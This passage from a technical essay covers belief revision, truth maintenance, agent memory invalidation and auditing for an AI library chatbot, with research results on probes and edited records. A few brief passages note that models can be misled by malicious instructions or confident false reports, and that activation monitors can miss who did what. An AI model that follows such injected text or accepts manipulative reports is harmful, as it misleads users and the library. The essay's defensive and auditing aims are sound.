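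The effect of a rule change also depends on whether it is retroactive. Suppose the library abolishes fines for students on 1 April. If the change applies only to future fines, Ana's March fine still stands. If it applies from 1 January, her fine is cancelled, along with any refusal based on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a model of legislative change needed an explicit representation of time to handle such cases.

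### What belief revision theory requires

The standard theory of belief change is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who set it out in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). It represents a person's beliefs as a set K that contains everything it entails. The philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted such a set as what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they have worked out all the consequences, which makes it a natural model for a commitment store.

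The theory has three operations. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence, together with enough others that the rest no longer entails it. Revision adds a sentence and keeps the result consistent, which it can do by first removing the opposite:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here * stands for revision, ÷ for contraction and + for expansion. AGM sets six basic requirements for revision:

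- The result contains everything it entails.
- The result contains the new sentence.
- The result contains nothing that the old set and the new sentence do not jointly entail.
- If the new sentence is compatible with the old set, nothing is lost.
- The result is consistent, unless the new sentence contradicts itself.
- Logically equivalent sentences have the same effect.

The guiding idea is minimal change, which means giving up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. But these six requirements do not enforce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they permit an operation that discards the entire old set whenever the new sentence contradicts it. A library system could satisfy all six and still erase its opening hours when Ana returns a book. Later work added requirements that protect unrelated beliefs.

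For contraction, AGM enforces minimal change through a postulate called recovery. If someone removes a sentence and then adds it back, all the original beliefs must return. This can produce absurd results. Suppose the store contains "Ana's atlas is overdue", which entails "Ana has an overdue book". The library finds that she has no overdue books and removes the general claim, so the claim about the atlas has to go too. Later, Ana keeps a novel too long, and the library adds the general claim back. Recovery then requires the store to conclude that the atlas is overdue too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls recovery the most debated postulate in the field.

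Another contested requirement is that the new sentence always enters the set. A chatbot that followed it would have to accept any member's claim to have returned a book. One alternative, screened revision, makes some beliefs immune and rejects any new sentence that contradicts them. The library could protect its written policy this way, but it should not protect the loan register, because clerks sometimes scan the wrong book.

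AGM treats all the sentences in K alike, including those that are there only because others entail them. A belief base instead lists the sentences that have independent standing and leaves the rest to be derived. The difference matters for Ana. These two bases entail exactly the same sentences:

{overdue(ana), ¬may_borrow(ana)}

{overdue(ana), overdue(ana) → ¬may_borrow(ana)}

If overdue(ana) is removed from both bases, the upper one still forbids Ana to borrow, but the lower one does not. A solver that only computes what the store entails gives the same results for both bases until someone edits them.

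### Ana returns the atlas

Suppose the store has saved the refusal as an entry of its own:

1. overdue(ana), from the loan register
2. overdue(x) → ¬may_borrow(x), from the lending policy
3. ¬may_borrow(ana), derived from entries 1 and 2

If the system deletes only entry 1 when Ana returns the atlas, entry 3 remains in the store with nothing to support it. The remaining entries are consistent, so a consistency check finds no error. But the solver then rejects the chatbot's correct answer that Ana may borrow.

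The leftover entry can also produce new errors. Suppose another rule lets anyone borrow who has no overdue book, unpaid fine or suspended card, and the register confirms that Ana has no overdue book or unpaid fine. Together with entry 3, that rule and those facts give a valid proof that her card is suspended, although it never was.

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) avoids this by storing the reasons for each conclusion. A conclusion is "in" if at least one of its reasons holds, and "out" otherwise. Suppose Ana also owes a fine, and the policy forbids loans to anyone who owes one. The refusal then has two reasons.

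| Event | Reason based on the atlas | Reason based on the fine | ¬may_borrow(ana) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the atlas is late and the fine unpaid | holds | holds | in |
| Ana returns the atlas | fails | holds | in |
| Ana pays the fine | fails | fails | out |

The system must also exclude circular reasons. If "Ana may not borrow" and "Ana is blocked" support each other, both could stay in the store after every independent reason for them has been removed.

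*An Assumption-Based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a conventional reasoning system as having two components, a problem solver that draws inferences and a truth maintenance system that records them. The record also works as a cache, so the solver never has to repeat an inference. Suppose the system refused a request from Ana because she had a late book, then withdrew the refusal when she returned it. If her next book is late, the old reason holds again and the system restores the refusal from the record.

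De Kleer's own version labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds, so it can keep several incompatible sets at once. Suppose the register lists the atlas as out but a clerk's note records its return. The refusal holds if the register is right or if Ana owes a fine. The system marks "the register is right" and "the note is right" as incompatible without choosing between them. If Ana owes a fine, she may not borrow in either case, and the chatbot can tell her so before anyone checks the shelf. If she doesn't, the answer depends on whether the atlas is back, so the chatbot has to wait. The drawback is that each independent assumption doubles the number of possible combinations.

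A commitment store with a solver can often use a simpler method, saving only the facts and rules and deriving the refusal again whenever someone asks. There is then no entry 3 to go out of date. The separate record of what the chatbot has said still shows the refusal on 3 March, but the solver should not use that refusal as a premise about what Ana may do today.

### Finding dependencies in a conversation

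When the solver derives a conclusion, the store can record exactly which formulas it used as reasons. Remarks made in conversation don't come with a proof. If the chatbot tells Ana "I've reserved a novel for you instead", that sentence doesn't link the reservation to the late atlas. Research on AI agents with long-term memory deals mainly with entries of this kind. However, *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, found that the field concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing, recovering or giving it up.

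*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit invalidation, where a record states that one entry replaces another, from implicit invalidation, where an event removes something that an entry depended on. Ana's return of the atlas explicitly ends overdue(ana) but only implicitly undermines the reservation. The paper's system, also called TRACE, checks an agent's old memories when the agent rejoins a team whose plans have changed. It did not consistently help on a benchmark of explicit replacements, but on a benchmark of implicit invalidation it raised accuracy by 18.5 to 27.5 percentage points over the best of five simpler methods, depending on the model. So a library gains little from extra checks for simple replacements in its register, but may gain a lot from them when later advice depends on the replaced fact.

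*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows such dependencies through a graph. It marks each entry as active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. In Ana's case, overdue(ana) would become superseded, the refusal it supported would need verification, and a decision that used the refusal, such as reserving the novel, would become historical only. The system keeps the text of all three, so it can still answer questions about the past. In the same tests, a method that had a model rewrite old memories in place got 58 of 100 questions about the past wrong.

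Each of the benchmark's 100 cases has one question about the current state, one about the past, and one that wrongly assumes the old fact still holds, as in "Since Ana still has the atlas, when can she borrow again?" PACMI made 3 errors on the 300 questions and the best rival made 29. All of these errors were on questions with an outdated assumption. Following the dependencies explains little of PACMI's advantage. Without that step it made 11 errors, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). A separate check for outdated assumptions mattered far more, since removing it raised the errors on those questions from 3 to 50.

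Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect is small because each case contains only six memories and the answering model sees up to five entries, which nearly always include the new evidence. With thousands of entries, the model might not see that evidence, so the effect could be larger. The test also gave PACMI dependencies that people had annotated in advance, and every case uses the same chain of three entries, so PACMI's perfect score for marking the affected entries shows only that the program follows the graph correctly. No case includes an independent second reason like Ana's fine, so the test doesn't measure whether PACMI casts doubt on conclusions that should stand.

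Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, address both gaps with a system called StateGraph. It looks for possible dependencies using cues such as a shared event, a tool call that used one entry to produce another, or words like "because". For each candidate, a language model then judges whether the dependent entry would still hold if the premise no longer did and all the other evidence stayed the same. If it wouldn't, the dependency is strict. If the premise contributes but the entry would hold without it, the dependency is weak. If the premise makes no difference, the two entries are only about the same subject.

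When a premise fails, StateGraph invalidates entries that strictly depended on it and marks weakly dependent entries as uncertain, unless it finds other support for them. Ana's refusal, for example, would stand if the record contained an unpaid fine.

To test this, Wang and colleagues wrote StateChangeBench, a set of 50 cases. In 40 of them, the consequences of a change spread to other entries over one, two, or three or more steps. Seventeen of the 50 are traps, such as an entry that still has independent support. The percentage scores in the table balance missed entries against wrongly invalidated ones. Mem0 and CUPMem are earlier memory systems.

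| System | One step | Two steps | Three or more | Over-invalidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 30.8 | 17.2 |
| Mem0 with StateGraph's propagation | 73.4 | 62.1 | 51.0 | 11.2 |
| CUPMem | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 | 10.6 |
| CUPMem with StateGraph's propagation | 79.2 | 70.4 | 61.7 | 7.9 |
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 | 5.2 |

The search for other support accounts for much of the result. Without it, over-invalidation, such as wrongly dropping a refusal like Ana's, rose from 5.2% to 21.0%, and the overall score fell from 79.5% to 68.2%. StateGraph used about 12,500 tokens and 92 seconds per case, compared with 90,600 tokens and 341 seconds for CUPMem.

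These figures are preliminary. Each group contains only 10 to 15 cases, Wang and colleagues ran no significance tests, and their records don't include the number of runs per system. StateGraph's search also found only 62.5% of the true dependencies. If the missing ones were spread evenly, the search would find every link in a chain of three only about 24% of the time (0.625³), yet StateGraph scored 75.1% on the longest chains. The missing dependencies may mostly be ones that don't affect the score, such as those leading to entries that should stay valid. Human annotators agreed only moderately on the type of dependency (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement), so part of the difficulty comes from the classification task itself.

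This is a reason for a library to let the solver derive as much as possible. The system can then use the model's judgment only for remarks with no formal derivation, and mark the doubtful ones for checking instead of deleting them.

### Conflicting reports and mistaken corrections

Before the system retracts anything, it has to decide whether to accept the new report. The simplest policy is to let the last entry win. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, compared it with Nous, a memory that stores a probability for each possible value and updates it with Bayes' rule. If a report with reliability r claims one of n possible values, the new probability of a value v is proportional to

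p(v) · r, if v is the claimed value

p(v) · (1 − r)/(n − 1), if it is not

Suppose the store gives a 10% probability to "Ana has returned the atlas" and 90% to "the atlas is still out". A report that she has returned it raises the 10% to 68% if the report's reliability is 0.95, but only to 14% if its reliability is 0.6.

On three conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long dialogues, the Bayesian update brought no benefit. A model judge accepted 69.6% of the answers with it and 72.5% when the latest entry simply overrode earlier ones, and a stricter measure of word overlap gave almost equal scores. Singh attributes this partly to the questions, since people in these dialogues seldom contradict themselves. The system had also assigned every report the same reliability, so it had no basis for giving one more weight than another.

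Singh then had a model estimate each report's reliability from its wording, with "confirmed" raising the estimate and "I think" lowering it. The results changed sharply on 60 invented scenarios with contradictory or outdated reports.

| Type of scenario | Nous with estimated reliability | Last entry wins | Model reads every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| stable fact, some false reports | 100% | 42% | 75% |
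| reliable and unreliable reports conflict | 100% | 25% | 83% |
| the fact changes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| the fact changed recently | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| false reports sound confident, true ones hesitant | 0% | 42% | 17% |

The whole gain comes from resisting false reports, since keeping the latest entry worked just as well when the fact had really changed. The perfect scores depend on how Singh built the scenarios, because confident wording coincides with true reports in every row but the last. A library should worry about that last row, since a member who wants to borrow has a reason to write "I definitely returned it" even if it isn't true.

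Singh caps each report's reliability according to its source, so confident wording cannot raise it above that cap. In a simulation with a cap of 0.2, even 50 false reports failed to overturn a fact that four trusted reports had established. But when a trusted tool passed on the false reports and they inherited its higher cap, they overturned the fact every time. The cap also blocks true corrections. With true reports capped at 0.3, accuracy on the contradiction scenarios fell from 100% to 54%.

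The formula helps explain this loss. When an atom can only be true or false, a report with a reliability below 0.5 lowers the probability of what it claims. The model assigned hesitant wording a reliability of about 0.23. At that reliability, a report that Ana returned the atlas would lower the probability that she did from 10% to 3%, so an honest but hesitant member would make the chatbot more certain that the atlas is missing. For true-or-false atoms, an uninformative source should therefore get 0.5, which leaves the probability unchanged, and only a source that is usually wrong should get less.

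Sometimes two reports conflict and there is no good reason to prefer either. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes a system, P-Mem, that can leave such a conflict open. It records the new value as an alternative, marks the current one as contested, and resolves the conflict when further evidence arrives. In 140 tests with two contradictory reports of an object's location, P-Mem flagged every conflict. It answered 97.9% of questions correctly once a later check had resolved the conflict. A model that read the original reports detected the conflict 96.4% of the time but then gave the right location in only 57.1% of cases, even though the record included the result of the check.

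P-Mem also labels outdated values "superseded" and values that were wrong "contradicted". The first label fits Ana's returning the atlas, and the second fits the model's confusing her with Anna. P-Mem keeps replaced values and links each to its successor, so it can undo a mistaken correction. In a test where a later message withdrew an update without repeating the earlier value, P-Mem restored the earlier value every time it had recorded the update, while a version that deleted old values never did.

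Recording the current value when each change arrives matters more as changes accumulate. Qin and Lu moved an object up to eight times and asked Qwen3-4B where it was. Qwen3-4B is a small model, so current frontier models would probably do better at reading the events in order.

| Number of moves | Current value recorded on arrival | Model reads retrieved events | Model reads events with their order marked |
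|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| 4 | 100% | 42.9% | 80.0% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.0% | 64.3% |

These tests supply each change in a form that is easy to record. On ordinary chat histories, the same approach gave outdated answers to 33.3% of questions about changed facts, because the model missed updates that people mentioned in passing. A larger model for extracting facts reduced this to 20.4%. It still spread 20,141 facts over 18,050 separate entries, and as a result many new values did not replace the old ones, just as late_return(ana) would not replace overdue(ana).

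Searching the original messages and removing any that a later message had replaced worked better, with 10.9% outdated answers. That method fails on questions that need a total. For example, the system treats each new film mentioned in a conversation as a replacement for the last one, so it discards the messages it needs to count how many films someone has watched.

P-Mem also uses the order in which reports arrive to determine which value is current. If a clerk enters Tuesday's return after Wednesday's new loan, the reports arrive in the wrong order, and the library needs the dates of the events. P-Mem's links also don't run from premises to conclusions. It could restore overdue(ana) after a mistaken correction, but it would still need something like Doyle's stored reasons to restore the refusal based on it.

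### When the store changes and the model does not

These edits don't change the language model's parameters. Suppose the library's website listed three-week loans for years, and the model learned this in training. On 1 April the library extends loans to four weeks and updates the store. For a book borrowed that day, the store entails a due date of 29 April, but the chatbot may still answer 22 April.

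Developers can edit a model's parameters directly, but Wang and colleagues cite benchmarks in which models can recall an edited fact and still fail to reason from it. Developers usually put the current facts in the prompt instead, so it matters how often a model follows them when they conflict with its training.

The FactConsolidation benchmark gives indirect evidence. It contains a long series of counterfactual facts, some of which replace earlier ones, and questions about the current values. Qin and Lu ran it with Qwen3-4B and P-Mem, asking 100 questions of each kind at each length.

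| Length of the series | Questions about one fact | Questions that combine facts | The same, with up to three look-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 tokens | 95% | 41% | 53% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 21% | 37% |
| 262,000 tokens | 88% | 11% | 29% |

When one supplied fact answered the question, the model nearly always used it. With the shortest series it was wrong in only five of 100 cases, so its training overrode the supplied fact at most five times. Combining facts was much harder. For example, if the series places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and Rome in Spain, a model that says the tower is in Italy has used one supplied fact and then fallen back on its training. The test doesn't separate such answers from ordinary failures to connect two facts. But even when the store had no recording errors, the model answered only 31% to 39% of these questions correctly with a single look-up on the shortest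 series, so most of the difficulty lies in how the model used the facts.

Models can also give up correct knowledge too easily. Xiong and colleagues cite a test in which Qwen3-235B answered questions correctly, then took part in a misleading group discussion whose content was stored in its memory. Afterward, it got 56.85% of those questions wrong. They also cite an experiment in which the memory system LightMem failed to adapt to an implicit change in 78.6% of cases, even though it had retrieved the new evidence. That conflict was between older and newer memories, not between memory and training, but it shows that giving a model a fact does not ensure that the model acts on it.

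How often models follow supplied facts therefore depends on how many steps separate the fact from the answer, and on whether the question or the conversation suggests a different answer. The library can remove some of those steps by having the solver work out the due date and giving the model "due on 29 April" instead of the loan date and the new rule. The solver should still check the reply, and the library can test separately whether the model's answers change when the store changes.

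The check can catch a wrong reply only if the store contradicts it. Suppose the library abolishes fines and deletes the rule that set them at €0.20 a day. The store now entails nothing about fines, so if the chatbot repeats the old rate from its training, the solver finds no contradiction. The library should instead replace the old rule with one stating that it charges no fines from the date of the change.

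## Auditing the store and testing its hold on the model

An auditor of the library's chatbot needs to check whether the rules in the store are the ones the library intended, and whether the chatbot's answers come from the store. Being able to read the store helps with the first question but can't settle the second, because answers that agree with the store may come from the conversation or the model's training. In that case, correcting the store won't change the answers.

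### What the rules permit

People can read every rule in a policy and still misjudge what the rules permit together. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) studies this problem in access policies for cloud storage. In these policies, as in Cedar, a denial always overrides a permission.

Their tool, PolicySummarizer, turns a policy into a formula and then into an automaton that accepts exactly the requests the policy allows. From the automaton it extracts a pattern that describes every permitted file path. The pattern is exact but often unreadable, and for one short policy about a musician's files it ran to more than 4,000 characters. A language model then shortens the pattern, in this case to the MP3 files in one folder and the lyrics in another. To catch the model's mistakes, the tool compares the short pattern B with the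 exact pattern A:

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity between the shortened pattern and the exact one is the number of paths that match both, divided by the number that match at least one. If it falls below a threshold set by the user, the tool shows the exact pattern instead. This check is necessary because for 27 of 546 policies, the shortened pattern had essentially nothing in common with the exact one. A shortened pattern can also score high and still omit something important. If the exact pattern covers a million harmless files and one confidential file, and the shortened pattern leaves out only the confidential one, the similarity is 0.999999. For important reviews, Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1.

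Forty-one graduate students and software engineers, who reported moderate experience with such policies, took part in a test of the tool. They described what a policy allowed and compared two versions of a policy, doing each task first with the raw policy and then with the summary.

| Sub-task | Correct with the raw policy | Correct with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy allows | 25 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
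| Name an allowed path outside the reports folder | 29 of 41 | 35 of 41 |
| List the paths that the new version adds | 18 of 41 | 39 of 41 |
| List the paths that the new version removes | 16 of 41 | 38 of 41 |

Accuracy on the hardest sub-task, in the last row, rose from 39% to 93%. The two versions were worded differently but allowed exactly the same requests, so the right answer to the last two questions was "none". Most participants got this wrong even though they had the complete text of both policies. Readable rules therefore don't guarantee that a reviewer understands their combined effect.

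Some of the improvement may come from practice, since everyone used the summary second. Vatsa and colleagues estimate this effect by attributing the whole gain in the second row to practice. In that row, the number of people who answered wrongly fell from 12 to 6. At that rate, practice alone would have raised the number of correct answers in the last row from 16 to about 28, well short of 38. But the summary states outright that nothing changed, so the study measures how well people can read a correct result. Participants didn't have to decide whether the policy was what its owner wanted.

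That decision remains with the library, but a solver can make it much smaller. Suppose the old lending rule refuses members with an overdue book unless they are staff, and a librarian's new version also exempts anyone who owes no fine. The cases that the old rule refuses and the new one doesn't are

overdue(x) ∧ ¬staff(x) ∧ ¬owes_fine(x)

The auditor can ask the librarian whether the library intends to lend to these members. Amazon's service generates similarly concrete situations for reviewers to judge.

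A language model's explanation of the rules is a poor substitute for this calculation. Vatsa and colleagues had reasoning models explain 587 policies and predict the outcomes of 20 requests per policy, half of them allowed. The explanations were fluent and stable, but the models predicted only 59% to 68% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models probably do better, but the solver can give the exact answer.

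### Changing one atom

To find out whether the store explains an answer, the auditor can change one atom, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answer changes as the rules require. Suppose the store contains overdue(ana) and no other fact against her. Under its rules, anyone can borrow unless they have an overdue book or an unpaid fine. The auditor works on a copy of the store and asks the chatbot each time whether Ana may borrow today.

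| Change to the copy | Answer the rules require |
|---|---|
| none | no |
| replace overdue(ana) with ¬overdue(ana) | yes |
| make the same replacement and add a fine for Ana | no |
| remove Ben's overdue book | no |

The model, the question and the conversation stay the same in every run. The solver must rederive the conclusions after each change, because a saved copy of the old refusal would spoil the test. The last two rows are controls. A chatbot that changed its answer after any edit would pass the second row but fail these.

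Since a model's answers can vary, each version needs several runs. If the chatbot refuses Ana in 20 of 20 runs with the original store and in 1 of 20 after the replacement, the atom has a strong effect on the answer. If it still refuses her in 19 of 20, the test has found no clear effect.

A null result has several possible causes. The chatbot may have received an old copy of the store, which the auditor can rule out by inspecting the exact text that went into the model. The model may also have received the new fact but failed to connect it with the rule. The auditor can check for this by asking, "Does Ana have an overdue book?" If the chatbot answers that she doesn't and still refuses the loan, it has processed the fact but isn't using it for the decision. It may be following an earlier refusal in the conversation or a pattern learned in training. Repeating the test in a new conversation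 can help distinguish between these two explanations.

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts*, apply a similar standard to experiments inside a neural network. They accept a null result as evidence only if a separate check shows that the intervention was strong enough to change the model's output. Otherwise, they call the result uninterpretable. They also compare the intervention with random ones of the same size.

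The auditor should also record the chatbot's drafts. When the solver checks replies after the model has written them, the chatbot may draft the same refusal in both runs and change it in the second only because the solver rejects it. Ana then gets the right answer because of the store, but the store hasn't changed what the model drafts, so any reply the check misses will still contain the old answer.

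### How often models follow an edited record

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran this kind of test on 12 open models. In each task the model writes a structured record, such as a checklist for grading a chemistry answer, and then gives a final answer that should follow from the record by a fixed rule. The researchers edited the record, left the question unchanged, and asked for the final answer again. The table gives averages over the 12 models.

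| Task | Edited record | Answer fits the model's own record | Answer fits both before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| grading chemistry answers | checklist | 63% | 46% |
| checking claims | answers to sub-questions | 70% | 46% |
| checking statements against tables | database query | 29% | 22% |
| predicting a program's output | values of variables at each step | 46% | 23% |

Agreement between an answer and a record therefore overstates the record's influence. This was most obvious in the largest model, Qwen3 235B. When it predicted a program's output, its answer fitted its own record 74% of the time but followed an edited record only 17% of the time. The smallest Qwen model followed the edited record 26% of the time. Somov and colleagues suggest that stronger models work out the result directly from the program, which is still in the prompt. On the grading task, where the score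 depends on adding up the checklist, larger models generally followed the edits better.

The models also tended to follow an edit more often when it introduced an error into a correct record than when it corrected a wrong one. This is a problem for a library, which edits its store mainly to correct errors.

Stronger instructions helped on one task and hurt on the other. When the prompt described the record as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", Qwen3 8B's score for fitting both versions rose from 52% to 63% on grading but fell from 31% to 21% on checking claims. Training the model to prefer answers that follow edited records raised the grading score to 73%. On checking claims, the same training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% and agreement with the model's own record from 72% to 93%. The score for fitting both versions, however, went from 31% to 29%, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy and agreement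 would have wrongly concluded that the record's influence had grown.

The most effective change was to have the model pass the record to a program that computed the answer. This cut the gap between the two scores to less than three percentage points in most combinations of model and task. The model then only has to copy the record correctly. The result supports letting the solver decide whether Ana may borrow, but it doesn't show that the model has started to rely on the record in its own reasoning. Somov and colleagues tested no closed models and switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so a library should run the test on the model it uses, and again whenever it changes models.

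### Checkpoints that an answer has to pass through

*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) proposes building models whose computation exposes intermediate checkpoints. People must be able to understand each checkpoint without a separate tool to decode it, and the model must be built so that changing a checkpoint changes the later computation. Yang calls this property generative interpretability. In Yang's example, a customer-service system shows the amount of a refund before paying it, so an employee can inspect and correct it.

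The second condition rules out many common kinds of explanation. A model's written reasoning is readable, but the answer may not depend on it. A tool that analyzes the network afterwards may describe the computation well, but the system has already produced its answer. Yang also considers one checkpoint too few, because it can't show which of several steps caused an error. But making every part of the network readable, with one concept per dimension, would sacrifice most of its capacity, because networks represent far more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts overlap.

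By this standard, whether a store qualifies depends on the system that uses it. If a solver decides about loans, overdue(ana) is a checkpoint, because the decision follows from it by proof. If the store is only text in a prompt, anyone can read it but nothing forces the model to use it. Yang's paper is a proposal without experiments, and its phrase "by construction" holds only if no information can bypass the checkpoint. That condition is hard to meet in a chatbot, which usually receives the whole conversation as well as the store.

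Concept bottleneck models show how hard this is to achieve. These models first predict a fixed list of concepts, such as "has an overdue book" and "owes a fine", and then compute an answer from those predictions. Researchers have extended the design to language models, but Yang describes these versions as mostly limited to simple concept matching within one subject.

Even when the final step receives only the concept values, those values can carry information they aren't supposed to, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose the model gives "has an overdue book" a value of 0.91 for students and 0.93 for everyone else. The final step can then treat students differently, although "student" isn't on the list. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that leakage makes a model harder to interpret and harder to control by editing its concepts. Even a correct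 edit, such as changing 0.91 to 1, removes the hidden information, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that accuracy may fall as a result.

One test for leakage shuffles the concept labels among the training examples and retrains the model. The labels then carry no information about the right answer, so a model that relies only on their meaning should do no better than guessing. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies this test to image recognition, where guessing gives 10% accuracy with ten classes and 1% with a hundred. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, so the problem is avoidable at least on that task. A solver also prevents extra information from leaking through the decimals of a concept's value, because its atoms are only true or false.

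### Atoms from words and atoms from activations

So far, every atom about what the chatbot holds has come from its words. Researchers can also look for atoms in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. To do this, they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from those numbers.

An atom taken from the chatbot's text and an atom found by a probe are evidence of different things. If the chatbot writes "Ana has an overdue book", it has committed itself, and anyone can compare the sentence with overdue(ana). A probe might find the same atom when the chatbot has said nothing about the book or has said the opposite. That would be evidence about what the network represents, but not a commitment. A model's statements about its own beliefs don't connect the two either. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned Moore's paradox as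 a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) reported that simple probes could recover the current state of people and objects in a story from a model's activations, and that changing those activations changed the model's text in predictable ways. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) recovered whole atoms. From the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", their probes extracted WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). To match each person with the right job, Feng et al. found a part of the activations in which "Greg" resembles "nurse" but not "physicist".

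Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They remained accurate in three situations where the model's answers contradicted its input text, including when malicious instructions in the text misled the model. This suggests that a library could use probes to flag cases for human review, such as when the chatbot tells Ana that she may borrow while a probe decodes overdue(ana).

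The alarm would cover only atoms that someone had chosen in advance. According to the 2024 version of the paper, the tests used a closed world with a finite set of predicates and properties. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a probe must be trained on known facts, and that a successful probe shows only that information is present. An intervention is needed to show that the model uses it.

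Matching people with their roles is also fragile. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) identifies a part of the activations that links people with their properties and could support monitoring, though its position shifts with the context. Dawlah and colleagues examined another candidate for monitoring, a small "workspace" within the activations that researchers can translate into words. In three models, probes could identify who did what to whom almost perfectly from the full activations, but they did worse with the workspace alone than with a random part of the same size. A monitor that read only the workspace could detect "Ana", "Ben", "lend" and "atlas" without detecting who lent the atlas to whom.

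### Opposite values for a statement and its negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without known facts by relying on a rule of logic. A statement and its negation must have opposite truth values. For each question, they gave the model one text with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and trained a probe to assign the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The training minimized

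[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while setting both probabilities to 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25.

Across five models of the time, the probe answered an average of 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When Burns and colleagues put wrong answers in the prompt to mislead the model, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%.

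Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the rule doesn't single out truth. A probe can instead track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether the member's name begins with A. If the probe gives "yes" 1 and "no" 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, both terms of the loss are zero for every question, regardless of whether the member has an overdue book.

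The proof shows that such probes exist, and experiments show that training can find them. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews. Many of the probes learned to detect the added word perfectly but did no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive. When the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, the probes learned her opinion instead. A probe can therefore satisfy the rule perfectly while tracking something other than the truth, and a store can likewise be consistent but full of errors.

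Later results are similarly uneven. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained such probes on Llama 2 7B from 30 random starting points. Accuracy was 99% on statements about cities and 87% on film reviews, but 59% on a test of cause and effect and 54% on a test of entailment, where guessing gives about 50%. On some datasets, accuracy also depended heavily on the starting point. Their reformulation has an exact solution, which removes that dependence, but its accuracy is about the same. They attribute the failures to datasets in which the paired texts don't isolate a single difference.

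*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting made-up statements, still includes the method as a baseline but needs labeled examples to determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". So a library would need verified facts before it could use such a probe to check its store, and its loan register already provides them.

### An audit routine

A regular audit should start with complete transcripts, because the store doesn't include claims the system failed to record. The auditor draws a random sample of claims with no matching entry, including claims in emails and other messages the chatbot sends. She translates each one by hand into the store's vocabulary, and the solver tests it against the store as it stood at the time. If none of 300 sampled claims contradicts the store, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all unrecorded claims do, because at a rate of 1% a sample that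 size would contain at least one contradiction about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Claims that don't fit the store's vocabulary need a separate sample and a person's judgment.

Next, the auditor traces a sample of entries back to their sources. Alglave and Cousot (2026) show in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* that an entry with a real source can still be out of date. In their example, an assistant checks a passport application and records that it is ready, and then the applicant edits a required field. The record remains true of the earlier draft but is no reason to submit the new one. Similarly, a 10:00 entry that Ana's account is clear can't be relied on after a clerk adds a fine at 10:30. For each entry, the auditor should establish that the source exists, that it supports this exact claim, and that nothing relevant has changed since. Alglave and Cousot's event records allow these checks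 because they store the evidence, the authority for the action, the time, and the messages that the system had selected for the model.

Some errors will remain even if the trace is perfect. Alglave and Cousot prove that a safeguard can make the right decision in every case only if situations it cannot distinguish always call for the same decision. If the register has identical records for an atlas on the returns trolley and an atlas at Ana's home, inspecting the register cannot settle whether she may borrow, so someone has to check the trolley.

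Finally, the auditor looks for rules that never fire. Of the 587 policies that Vatsa and colleagues analyzed, 41 (7%) allowed no requests. Most of the 587 were artificial variants of real policies, so the 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary companies. The fault is easy to miss by reading, but a solver can test whether a rule's conditions can ever be true together, and whether removing the rule would change any decision. If a rule passes both tests but hasn't fired all year, the auditor can create a fictional member who meets its conditions and ask the chatbot for a loan. The rule may only cover a rare event. But if it depends on late_return(x) and the register writes only overdue(x), the chatbot will grant a loan that the library meant to refuse.

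## Measuring whether contradictions fell or moved

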